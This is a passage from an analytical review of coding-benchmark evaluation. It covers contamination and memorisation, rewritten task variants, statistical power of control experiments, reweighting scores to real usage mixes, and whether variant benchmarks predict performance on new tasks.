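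The agents' behaviour fits this explanation as well as it fits memorisation. With all four levels applied, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions and DeepSeek 116% more, and over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project. On one Django task, the agent went from 37 actions to 217 and still submitted the same patch. In the original project, it had searched for the method name pattern `get_.*_display` and found the faulty code immediately. A developer who had used Django for years would probably have done the same without having seen this bug.

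A model can know a popular library well without remembering the fix to a particular issue. Renaming disrupts both kinds of knowledge, so a drop doesn't show that the model had memorised solutions, even if it comes entirely from lost familiarity. Familiarity with Django helps with work on Django, though it would make the score a poor guide to performance on a company's private code.

### Could 110 new tasks have revealed a loss?

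Chen and colleagues ran a control to check whether their rewrites make tasks harder. They used 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark, all created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model could not have memorised the solutions, so any drop must come from added difficulty or chance. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%) both before and after the rewrites. The researchers conclude that the rewrites remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

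The design is right, but the sample is too small to support this conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 percentage points, or 24% of its successes. On the new tasks, the same proportional loss would be four or five of the 19 successes, or 4.1 percentage points.

Even a perfectly clean result of that size would not have been statistically significant. Suppose five tasks had gone from solved to unsolved and none had gone the other way. If the rewrites had no effect, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and all five would point the same way with probability

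2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

which is above the usual 5% threshold.

A real result would be messier, because some outcomes change by chance. Assume that the tasks are independent, that each version gets one run, and that 10% of the tasks (11 of 110) have different outcomes in the two versions. With a true loss of 4.1 points, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.10 − 0.041²) / 110) ≈ 0.030

or 3.0 points. The control would then have only about a 28% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% level, and less with an exact test. A chance of 80% would take about 450 tasks. Averaging over several runs would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't add tasks.

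Under the same assumptions, the observed difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with no loss or with losing a third of the model's successes. It is evidence against a loss of 11.2 points, as on the old tasks, which would have been 12 of the 19 successes. But rewriting a task can only lower the score if the model had solved the original, so the proportional loss seems the better comparison.

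The new tasks are also much harder for this model. Its 19 successes may be mostly simple fixes that an agent can make without knowing the project well, and renaming would affect such fixes least. If the model had solved 47% of the new tasks, as it did with the old ones, about 120 tasks would have been enough to detect a 24% loss, assuming that a fifth of the outcomes differed between versions.

The number of actions is better evidence for Chen and colleagues' interpretation. It rose by 76% on the old tasks and by only 8% on the new ones, so the rewrites evidently disrupted the agent's work much more on familiar projects. They also report larger increases for long-established, widely used projects. This supports a role for familiarity, but it can't distinguish knowledge of a project from memory of its fixes. The control also covers only one of the four models.

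### Does rewriting a benchmark clean it?

Even if memorisation explains only part of a drop, rewriting the tasks might still keep an old benchmark usable. This would work if exposure to the originals gave no advantage on the variants, that is, if m were close to zero.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a drop shows memorisation, citing a 2023 experiment in which training a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions raised its score to GPT-4's level. Training on one wording of a question can evidently help a model with another. Filters that look for matching strings of words did not catch the rephrased questions.

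Angulo and colleagues also describe "distributional" contamination, in which a test item is new but its pattern is common in the training data. Their remedy is to generate new items or alter existing ones. Evaluators should choose the kinds of change before scoring and report the original and variant scores with confidence intervals. A difference larger than chance would explain is then "evidence, not proof" of contamination.

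Generating new items works less well once the templates are public, as Turbulence's are. A developer could fill them in with thousands of other values and train on the results. An evaluator who then drew fresh values would never repeat a training question, but the model would have practised every template. It would score equally well on old and new variants, so M − m would be zero and would not reveal the inflation. The model would really have learned to sum the even numbers between any two indices, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles templates it hadn't practised.

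Another weakness of equivalent variants is that the underlying answer never changes. SchrodingerRepo draws new names for each evaluation, which prevents a model from memorising one fixed copy. But a model trained on many renamed copies of a bug could learn to recognise it by the structure of the code, and the same fix would still work. Newly written tasks avoid this problem until they enter the training data too.

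The most thorough comparison of rewriting methods does not involve code. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 methods on five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and reading. They chose ten models that three detection methods had judged free of contamination, then trained each one on the benchmarks. This gave them the clean scores that studies of commercial models lack. They used two measures:

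- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model has the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and the contaminated model have the same result.

Requiring the same result on each question is stricter than requiring the same average. A model could get two questions out of five right both before and after a rewrite, but a different two each time. The average would stay the same even though the test had begun to measure something else.

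The table shows some of the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after the milder form of contamination.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Six rewrites combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New question that analyses the same concept | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Replacing words with synonyms barely reduced the advantage from contamination. Writing new questions nearly eliminated it but changed what was tested. For example, a question about the products of one chemical reaction became a request to compare that reaction with others of its type. No method that kept the meaning resisted contamination significantly better than the original questions on every benchmark, and no method did well on both measures.

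Resistance slightly underestimates how well a rewrite blocks memorised answers, because training on a benchmark can change a model's answers for reasons other than memory. Even a rewrite that blocked memorised answers completely could score below 1. The results also may not carry over to code. Guan and colleagues found one combined rewrite for code that almost removed the benefit of contamination, but it also lowered the scores of the ten ordinary models by 13 to 28 points, so it probably has low fidelity too.

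Some later work tries to correct the model instead of changing the benchmark. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) makes small changes to the model's internal numerical representation of the question, to stop the question from triggering a memorised answer. An outside evaluator can't do this to a model that is available only through its maker's service. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) points out that some other corrections need an uncontaminated version of the model for comparison, and proposes a method that doesn't need one.

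For coding benchmarks, de Koning suggests training two models that differ only in whether their training data included the benchmark. A good rewrite would lower the score of the exposed model and leave the other unchanged. The unexposed model's drop would measure h directly, and the difference between the two drops would measure M − m. Guan and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, but they trained for 20 rounds on the benchmark alone, which is much more exposure than a model is likely to get from a few copies scattered through its training data.

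## Do generated variants resemble the tasks people bring to a model?

Even a benchmark that no model has memorised can mislead if its tasks differ from those in real use, because its score estimates performance under the generator's mix of tasks. If s₁ to s_K are a model's success rates on K kinds of task, and g₁ to g_K are the shares of those kinds among the generated tasks, the expected score is

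g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + g_K s_K

Performance in real use is the same sum with the target distribution's shares, w₁ to w_K, instead of the generator's. The two sums can differ even if the evaluator measures every success rate exactly.

Suppose 80% of a group of users' requests are of type A, such as writing a short function, and 20% are of type B, such as repairing a bug in existing software. Suppose also that a generator produces 20% type A tasks and 80% type B.

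| Model | Type A | Type B | Real use (80% A, 20% B) | Generated set (20% A, 80% B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Model X is better for these users, but model Y leads by 20 points on the generated set. If w is the share of requests that are type A, X's lead is 0.5w − 0.3, so X is ahead whenever type A makes up more than 60% of requests. Y is the better choice for a team that mostly repairs bugs.

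GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). If 80% of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, these scores imply a success rate of 83.8% for that user. With the proportions reversed, the implied rate is 62.3%.

### What reweighting can repair

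An evaluator who knows the real mix can easily correct wrong proportions by calculating the success rate for each type separately and combining the rates with the real weights. Model X's success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 then give 0.82, whatever mix the generator produced.

Reweighting makes the score less precise. With 100 independent tasks in the generator's proportions, only 20 are of type A, but they carry 80% of the weight. The standard error of X's reweighted score is 5.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for 100 tasks in the real proportions. The 100 generated tasks therefore give only about as much precision as 40 tasks in the real proportions.

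The evaluator also has to estimate the mix, for example from logged requests. If 8 of 10 logged requests are of type A, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from 49% to 94%. This includes the 60% at which the models tie, so 10 requests are too few to tell which model is better. If 80 of 100 are of type A, the interval is 71% to 87%, and X scores higher across the whole interval. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes a method that carries this uncertainty about the mix into the final reliability estimate.

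Evaluators often have no log of real usage. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) lacked such data, so it set default weights in proportion to the sizes of the test datasets. Averaging a benchmark's scores over all its tasks also weights each group of tasks by its size, though evaluators usually don't say so.

Reweighting can't help with kinds of task that the generator never produces, because the model's success rates on them are unknown. If such tasks make up 30% of real use and the model scores 0.82 on the rest, its overall success rate could be from 0.57 to 0.87.

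SWE-bench has gaps of this sort. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compared it with 14,603 records of people using coding agents. Programming made up 53.1% of the records with an assigned task type and 100% of the SWE-bench tasks. The comparison uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares and ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The total variation for task type is 0.47, so 47% of the benchmark would have to be other kinds of task to match real use.

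The mix of programming tasks differs too. *REAP* (2026) built a benchmark from developers' sessions with an agent in one company's code. The two most common kinds of task were feature requests and refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Bug fixes were less common. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) classified 86.4% of SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes, and found only two refactorings among the 1,231 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro combined.

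Generating more variants of these tasks would not fill the gap. A thousand rewritten versions of a Django bug would improve the estimate for that kind of task but leave the success rate on refactoring almost as uncertain as before. Having few families is a separate source of sampling error.

A generator can also produce variants that nobody would write. These should get no weight, but they count as much as any other variant, so failures on them lower the score just as failures on unsolvable variants do. To remove them, an evaluator must first decide which ones they are, and people disagree about that.

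### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced the problem of matching tests to real use long before language models. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described an operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. The profile lists each of the system's operations with its probability. In Musa's (1999) example of a product that forwards phone calls and faxes, one operation is a voice call that a subscriber without a pager answers, which has a probability of 0.18. Drawing test cases with these probabilities makes the tests match real use, as Claessen and Hughes later recommended for random testing.

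Another approach, partition testing, divides the possible inputs into classes and tests a few from each. The classes might come from the specification, the structure of the code or a programmer's suspicions. Duran and Ntafos found this almost equally as good at exposing failures as drawing inputs at random, although it seems like the better method. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) extended their analysis in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* to find out why the two methods performed so similarly.

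Partition testing works perfectly only if each class is homogeneous, meaning that its inputs all succeed or all fail. One test per class is then enough. In practice, classes mix successes and failures, so a passing test proves little about the other inputs in its class. A task family is a class in this sense, and Turbulence's results show that many families are not homogeneous for a given model.

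Hamlet and Taylor argue more broadly that finding failures and building confidence require different tests. Strange inputs are good for finding failures, but only tests that follow typical use can justify confidence in everyday performance. Chen, Kuo and Liu describe the same division in how testers choose random inputs in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing*. Testers draw inputs from an operational profile to assess reliability, but often draw them uniformly to find bugs.

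Finding many failures may not improve a program much. Suppose one method finds ten bugs that each affect one use in a million, and another finds a single bug that affects one use in a thousand. Fixing the single bug prevents 100 times as many failures as fixing the other ten. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) showed mathematically in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that the method that finds the most failures can therefore leave a program less reliable than a method that finds fewer. They also constructed cases in which searching for bugs works better, and concluded that neither approach is always better.

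Rare failures are still worth looking for if they would be catastrophic. Hamlet and Taylor regard partition testing as the only way to look for them, because tests that imitate normal use will probably never trigger one.

The share of unusual generated variants that a model fails is not an estimate of how often it will fail on the coding tasks its users bring.

### Turbulence's questions

Honarvar and colleagues limited Turbulence's values to single characters and numbers of one to three digits, and did not base them on data from real requests. The mix of short and long numbers also depends on how they are generated. If every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, 90% have three digits. If the generator first chooses the number of digits at random, only a third do. The paper mentions "digit-based ranges", which sounds more like the second method.

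Turbulence never uses longer numbers or words as values, so reweighting its results can't show how a model handles them. A model might correctly insert "W" after every space but make mistakes when it has to insert a word after another word.

Honarvar and colleagues followed no particular framework in choosing which questions to write. Of the 60 templates, 46 involve searching and 44 involve manipulating lists, while only two use NumPy matrices. Each template requires one self-contained function with fixed values, which they acknowledge is unusual.

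They caution that 60 neighbourhoods may not capture the full range of real programming tasks, and they do not expect their specific findings to carry over to other models or programming languages. They see the lasting contribution as the method, which others could apply to different questions.

Turbulence defends its choice of questions on the grounds that a model useful in real projects should at least be able to solve problems that a beginner or intermediate programmer can solve. Success on the benchmark is therefore close to a minimum requirement. A low score would be a reason for concern, but a high one wouldn't show that the model can work on a large project.

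The defence is harder to apply to odd questions such as the one with exclusive bounds of 0 and 1, which few beginners would have to answer. But Honarvar and colleagues point out that programming tools increasingly generate prompts automatically, with no person to notice an odd combination of values.

There is some evidence that software now writes many of the prompts that coding agents receive. Kim and colleagues examined 1,589 opening requests from real coding-agent sessions. A language model had generated 542 of them and another tool had inserted text into 273, together just over half. Most of the generated requests were plans that Claude Code had written in an earlier step.

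This supports the general argument better than it supports Turbulence's particular questions, because a plan from Claude Code is very different from a template with two indices filled in. Honarvar and colleagues give no figures on how often software produces questions like theirs, or what values those questions contain.

How much the odd cases matter depends on how often they occur. If one prompt in 1,000 has unusual bounds and a model fails all of them, its overall success rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, a company whose software sends the model a million prompts a day would still get 1,000 wrong programs a day.

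### Natural and unnatural rewrites

Rewritten code raises the same question in a different form, since few developers would call a variable `uoWIfiQc`.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues asked developers to judge how natural such changes are. They first interviewed four senior developers to establish criteria, and three of the four were unsure what "natural" meant. Ten developers then rated more than 1,000 rewrites of functions from Defects4J, made with 18 rules from earlier research. They considered 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural, with the rest in between. They rated changes to individual statements unnatural most often, in 62.4% of cases.

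The researchers then tested automated repair tools on the rewritten bugs. Of the rewrites that changed a tool's result, 52.4% were natural, so nearly half the apparent fragility seems to come from code that developers might never write.

However, only 58.8% of the rewrites were natural. If both percentages cover the same set of rewrites, the unnatural ones were about 1.3 times as likely as the natural ones to change a result. Removing the unnatural ones reduces the number of failures mainly because it removes so many tests. Natural rewrites still changed the results for 8.8% to 29.4% of bugs, depending on the tool, and some of these changes were improvements.

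The ratings had a clearer effect on comparisons between tools. The tools' relative robustness changed considerably when Le-Cong and colleagues left out the unnatural rewrites. An evaluator could therefore choose a different repair tool depending on which rewrites the test includes.

De Koning and colleagues used these ratings to choose CodeCocoon's rewrites, because unnatural code can cause false alarms. That is a good reason to exclude unnatural code from an estimate of everyday performance. It is a weaker reason in security work, where people obfuscate code on purpose, or when the aim is to find failures. Unnatural code can also change the task, as when agents noticed the odd code and restored the original.

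A rating of "natural" means that a developer could plausibly write the code, but it doesn't measure how often developers do. In Python, a `for` loop over a list and the equivalent `while` loop are both natural, but the `for` loop is the usual choice. A generator that produced each form half the time would pass a check for naturalness, even though it would produce `while` loops more often than developers do.

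Human ratings are expensive, so Le-Cong and colleagues also tried to automate them. Their measure compares how well a language model can predict the code before and after the rewrite. Given one natural and one unnatural rewrite, it ranks them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Filtering variants with this measure could introduce another bias, because it would tend to remove code that language models predict poorly. The removed code may be the natural variants on which the tested models would do worst.

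### Learning from real requests

Some recent benchmarks are based on records of what people ask models to do. The simplest way is to use the requests themselves, as *REAP* does, but companies often can't publish their users' code and messages. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) instead matches its mix of tasks to internal statistics about real requests. It builds each task from an existing code change or business scenario and rewrites the description in colloquial language. Tencent can therefore publish the tasks without exposing any user's data, but outsiders can't check the statistics.

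Researchers can also keep the tasks and tests of an existing benchmark and rewrite only the requests. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, turned the benchmark's issue reports into messages like those developers type to an assistant. According to Kim and colleagues, it based the rewrites on patterns in real developers' interactions but changed several features of each report at once. Readers therefore can't tell whether the wording or the missing information caused a drop in success.

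*RealSWE*, from August 2026, separates the two. Kim and colleagues used *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of sessions that developers agreed to share, to learn what requests look like. They took the opening request of each session and kept those in two of the dataset's eight categories, writing new code and debugging. After removing text that software had written or inserted, and some other unsuitable requests, they had 718 requests from 5,851 sessions.

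GPT-5.4 then identified the kinds of information in each request and in the issue reports of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro:

| Information | Real requests | SWE-bench reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

Most of the real requests (88%) contained only a statement of the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a few extra details such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark's reports. The real requests were also mostly casual, while nearly all the benchmark's reports were formal.

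To make variants, the researchers sorted the text of each report into these fields and had GPT-5.4 rephrase it in the style of a typical user. They could then include or leave out any field. This method required reports with every field, although the researchers filled in missing details of the software environment themselves. After quality checks, 381 of 1,229 tasks remained, and the benchmark uses one short variant of each.

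All seven models did worse on the short requests. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Model | Original reports | Short requests | Relative drop | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 14.8% | 1 → 1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 13.2% | 2 → 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 16.2% | 3 → 4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 10.3% | 4 → 2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 15.9% | 5 → 5 |
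| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 12.8% | 6 → 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 7 → 7 |

The average drop was 6.4 percentage points, about 14% of the original successes. It is well supported, since every model lost a similar share.

The change in ranking is less certain. MiMo V2.5 Pro went from 1.0 points behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 points ahead. Kim and colleagues report that this shift is statistically significant (p = 0.04) when a task counts as solved if at least two of the three runs succeed. But this pair, which had changed places, was selected from the 21 pairs that seven models form. Testing all 21 at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance.

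### How close is *RealSWE* to real use?

The benchmark's mix of tasks differs somewhat from the real one, but some differences are easy to correct. About 59% of the 718 requests were bug fixes, compared with 50% of the benchmark's tasks. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. With the real proportions, the overall drop would be 6.9 points instead of 6.4.

The benchmark also leaves out the 12% of real requests that contain more information, but this probably matters little. Desired behaviour was by far the most useful field for bug fixes, adding about 8 points, but only 5.4% of real bug requests included it. Including it in the same share of the benchmark's bug-fix tasks would raise their average success rate by about 0.4 points.

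The variants are more uniform in style than real requests. Every variant is casual, imperative, confident and not in the first person, because each was the most common choice in *SWE-chat*. Only 51.3% of the real requests were imperative, so at most about half could have had all four features. Kim and colleagues found no consistent effect of style on success, so this difference shouldn't change the scores much.

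Reweighting can't correct other differences. The 718 requests come from 12% of the sessions, and the researchers left six categories out of the benchmark. The benchmark also excludes requests written by software, which would belong in the target distribution if the aim were to measure agents' performance across all their actual use. Developers who agree to share their sessions may not be typical users.

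The tasks still come from SWE-bench, and the selection made them less typical of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the selected tasks from their original reports, compared with 63.0% of the excluded ones. Kim and colleagues take this as reassurance that they hadn't picked easy tasks, but choosing harder ones is also a bias if the aim is to represent a mix of tasks.

### Do short requests leave out something the agent needs?

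The first step in the experiment was to rephrase the reports without removing any information. On average, success stayed the same on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points on new features, where no individual model's change was statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues then removed one field at a time from the bug reports and tested four of the models. Removing the extra details, the software environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points, from 54.4% to 46.4%. For new features, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one of the four models.

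Desired behaviour may matter so much because the tests depend on it. One of the short requests asks the agent to fix an error in the documentation tool Sphinx, which reports a duplicate glossary term when two entries differ only in capitalisation. The request allows the agent to treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms, or to keep treating them as the same term and suppress the warning. If the tests accept only one of these fixes, an agent that chooses the other fails even though its solution is reasonable.

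The risk is greater for tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which make up at least 45% of the benchmark. These tasks come with a list of requirements describing the behaviour the tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list with the issue report before sorting the text into fields. A variant that contains only the problem statement may omit some of these requirements, while the tests stay the same.

The short requests are therefore not equivalent variants. Part of the drop may come from a real weakness in the agents, which fail to infer what the user wants from the code and context. Another part may come from requests that don't contain enough information for anyone to infer it. The models still solved 46.4% of the bug fixes from the problem statement alone, so the missing information is often unnecessary or possible to infer.

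In real use, people can often correct a model's wrong guess. Sessions in *SWE-chat* usually run over several turns, and users are often particular about what they want changed. *RealSWE* gives the agent a single message and no chance to ask a question, so it measures success on the first attempt. A simulated user who knew the full report could answer questions and object to a wrong patch, but to make this realistic, an evaluator would need to know how often real users do each. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes similar usage models for ordinary software, which give the probability of moving from each state of use to the next.

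The experiment also did not include the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Better models may infer more from a short request, but no model can reliably guess which of two equally plausible behaviours the user wants.

An evaluator could find out how many requests are ambiguous in this way by asking several developers who know the project to write down the behaviour they would expect from each request. A failure is evidence against the agent when the developers agree with the tests, but it may not be when they disagree with one another.

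## Do scores over variants predict performance on new tasks better than fixed items do?

Papers on variant benchmarks often describe their scores as more reliable than scores on fixed items. That can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The score repeats. An evaluator can test this by measuring the same model again, with new runs or a newly generated set of variants.
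- The score ranks models stably. This test takes several models and at least two sets of tasks, preferably from different families.
- The score predicts results elsewhere. For this, an evaluator needs the same models' scores on fixed items, on variants, and on new tasks that belong to neither set.

A score can be repeatable without predicting how well a model will do on new tasks. A model that has memorised a benchmark will get the same high score every time and may still fail on tasks it hasn't seen.

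*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should care most about how well a benchmark predicts performance on outside tasks, measured as the correlation between agents' ranks on the two. It cites a 149-team contest with a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. In the planning track, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams. In the execution track it was −0.13 for 13 teams, but the confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking may have had some predictive value there too.

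One proposed test uses paraphrased and renamed tasks as the outside tasks. It would measure how well scores on fixed items predict scores on variants, but not which of the two better predicts scores on new tasks.

### The nearest direct tests

The closest test of this question is a study of common sense, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 models on four well-known multiple-choice benchmarks and a reworked version of each. Two of the reworked versions paraphrase the questions, which makes them equivalent variants, and the other two leave out flawed questions. They then compared the model rankings with those on eight other tasks, such as working out what a character falsely believes.

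The reworked versions were no better at predicting the other rankings. The clearest difference favoured the original WinoGrande, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief ranking, compared with 0.35 for the paraphrased version. The eight tasks had 31 to about 200 questions each, so the study could have missed a small advantage for the reworked versions.

Nobody seems to have published a study of this for coding benchmarks, but Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) provide the data for a small one in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their tool, GeneBench, makes programs more complicated without changing what they do, for example by adding threads or calls to outside libraries. They had 13 models repair bugs in the original and rewritten versions of two benchmarks, and in 94 tasks from SWE-bench. The correlations in the table are calculated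 from their published scores.

| Benchmark | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rank correlation with SWE-bench, original | Rank correlation with SWE-bench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 66.4% | 45.3% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| ClassEval | 32.1% | 20.6% | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The models solved an average of 17.6% of the SWE-bench tasks. Their average scores on the rewritten benchmarks are closer to this than their averages on the originals, and Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand conclude that GeneBench can stand in for real-world tasks. But any change that made the bugs harder would also have lowered the averages. Individual models often scored very differently on the rewritten benchmarks and on SWE-bench. GPT-4o and WizardCoder-33B both repaired 21.0% of the rewritten ClassEval bugs, but they solved 47.9% and 7.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, respectively.

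The rank correlations are a fairer test, but they are inconclusive. The rewritten HumanEval predicted the SWE-bench ranking somewhat better than the original, while rewriting made almost no difference for ClassEval. With 13 models, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of more than 0.2. Two models scored zero on SWE-bench, probably because they couldn't take in enough text. Without them, the correlations are 0.56 and 0.68 for HumanEval, and 0.35 and 0.36 for ClassEval. The SWE-bench tasks were also old and public, so they are a poor substitute for new ones.

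### How far rankings on variants agree with fixed ones

Most variant benchmarks have only been compared with the benchmarks they came from. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) presents an early example, EvoEval. GPT-4 turned HumanEval problems into five sets of 100 new ones, and the researchers checked each problem by hand. For example, the Difficult set adds requirements, and the Combine set merges two problems into one.

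On average, the 51 models scored 39.4% lower on the new sets than on HumanEval. Most of the new problems are harder, so the drop isn't evidence that HumanEval was unreliable. The rankings are more informative. In the published scores, the rank correlation between HumanEval and the Difficult set is about 0.95 across 50 of the models, but only about 0.55 among the ten that scored highest on HumanEval.

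WizardCoder-1.1 and Phind-CodeLlama-2, two of the stronger models, solved 73.8% and 70.7% of HumanEval, but 48% and 22% of the Difficult problems. On the Combine problems, Phind-CodeLlama-2 solved 25% and WizardCoder-1.1 solved 20%. How the two models compare therefore differs between the generated sets, as well as between those sets and HumanEval. Xia and colleagues didn't test which ranking best predicted performance on later tasks. SWE-ABS and *RealSWE* also reordered some leading models, but neither included such a test.

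*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) gives a clearer example of variants correcting a ranking. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to put old programming problems into new settings, such as a bank or a hospital, without changing the required program. In an experiment with deliberately leaked problems, it measured how likely a model was to succeed at least once in three attempts, either at the same problem or at three variants of it.

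| Model | Fixed problem | Three variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on leaked problems | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on leaked problems | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.64 |

After the leak, the smallest model beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the fixed problems but came last on the variants. The leak made little difference to the trained models' scores on a second benchmark they hadn't seen, so the variants predicted those scores better than the fixed problems did. But this leak was extreme. The six models not trained on leaked data came in the same order on the fixed problems and the variants, apart from ties, so the variants added nothing to their ranking.

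DyCodeEval's scores varied little across ten generated sets. All ten came from the same original problems, so this shows that scores are stable across new variants of those problems, but not that they would be for variants of other problems. Stable scores don't rule out faulty variants either, because sets with a similar share of faulty problems could give nearly identical averages. In a manual check, 95% of the problems written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the originals, compared with 83% for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku.

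A newer benchmark, SWE-FLUX, generates variants of questions about what a program does as it runs. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) describes how the benchmark searches for variants that GPT-5.4 gets wrong. GPT-5.4 answered all 58 original questions correctly, but only 43.1% of the variants. Gemma4-31B fell from 48.3% to 24.1%, and GPT-OSS-20B from 46.6% to 24.1%. GPT-5.4 still scored highest on the variants, even though the search selected for its errors and its score therefore understates how well it would do on ordinary variants compared with the other two models.

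Fixed benchmarks also often rank models in nearly the same order as each other. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.88 between two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC 22-24, so about 94% of model pairs come in the same order on both. The correlation between OlympiadBench and OmniMath was 0.99. An evaluator may therefore learn nothing new from a variant benchmark that reproduces the original's ranking.

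### A study that would answer the question

A direct test could start with 200 public coding tasks and about 40 models from ten developers. Each model would attempt every original task five times, and five variants of each task once. Both scores would come from 1,000 runs per model on the same 200 underlying tasks, so the only difference would be the use of variants. Making and checking variants costs money, so a third set should contain the original tasks and as many newly written ones as the same total budget would buy.

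The outcome to predict would be each model's score on several hundred private tasks, written after the newest model's training and based on other projects. For each set, the researchers would fit a straight line to the results of nine developers' models,

predicted score = a + b × (score on the set)

and use it to predict the scores of the tenth developer's models. After they had left out each developer in turn, the average absolute difference between predicted and actual scores would be the set's prediction error. The line corrects for differences in difficulty, so a set couldn't win merely by being as hard as the private tasks, as the GeneBench averages did.

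The study should also report errors in rank, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does when it uses results on one benchmark to predict results on another that measures the same ability. A prediction from release dates alone would be a useful baseline, since newer models tend to do better across tasks. Researchers would need to resample both the models and the private tasks to test whether any difference could be due to chance.

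If variants help mainly by removing the benefit of memorisation, their advantage should be largest when some models have seen the original tasks and others haven't. It could disappear if all the models have had similar exposure.

### Collecting new tasks instead

Evaluators can also rule out memorised solutions by replacing old tasks with truly new ones. According to Chen, Pusarla and Ray, LiveCodeBench keeps collecting problems from programming websites and uses their dates to choose ones that can't have been in a model's training data. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that SWE-rebench does something similar with software projects on GitHub.

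But scores on new tasks are harder to compare over time. *Code2Bench* (2025) tested models on recently written functions and found that a model scoring over 90% on HumanEval could score 40.1% on the new functions. The paper attributes the drop largely to memorisation of the old problems. The new functions were also more complex, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of memorisation alone. Chen, Pusarla and Ray make the same objection to new collections in general. Evaluators can reduce the problem by running a few older models on each new set, as long as those models remain available.

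Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to keep some tasks out of training data in other ways. Their benchmark has 731 public tasks, 858 that they keep private for later checks, and 276 from the private code of start-up companies. Two models appear in the published results for both the public and the start-up tasks:

| Model | Public tasks | Start-up tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% |
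| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 15.7% |

The models scored almost the same on the public tasks, but GPT-5 did clearly better on the start-up tasks. If both sets of runs used the same settings, the public scores predicted this difference poorly. Two models are too few to judge how well the benchmark predicts performance, and these 2025 results don't reflect what current models can do. Comparing many models on the public tasks and the 858 private ones would be much more informative.

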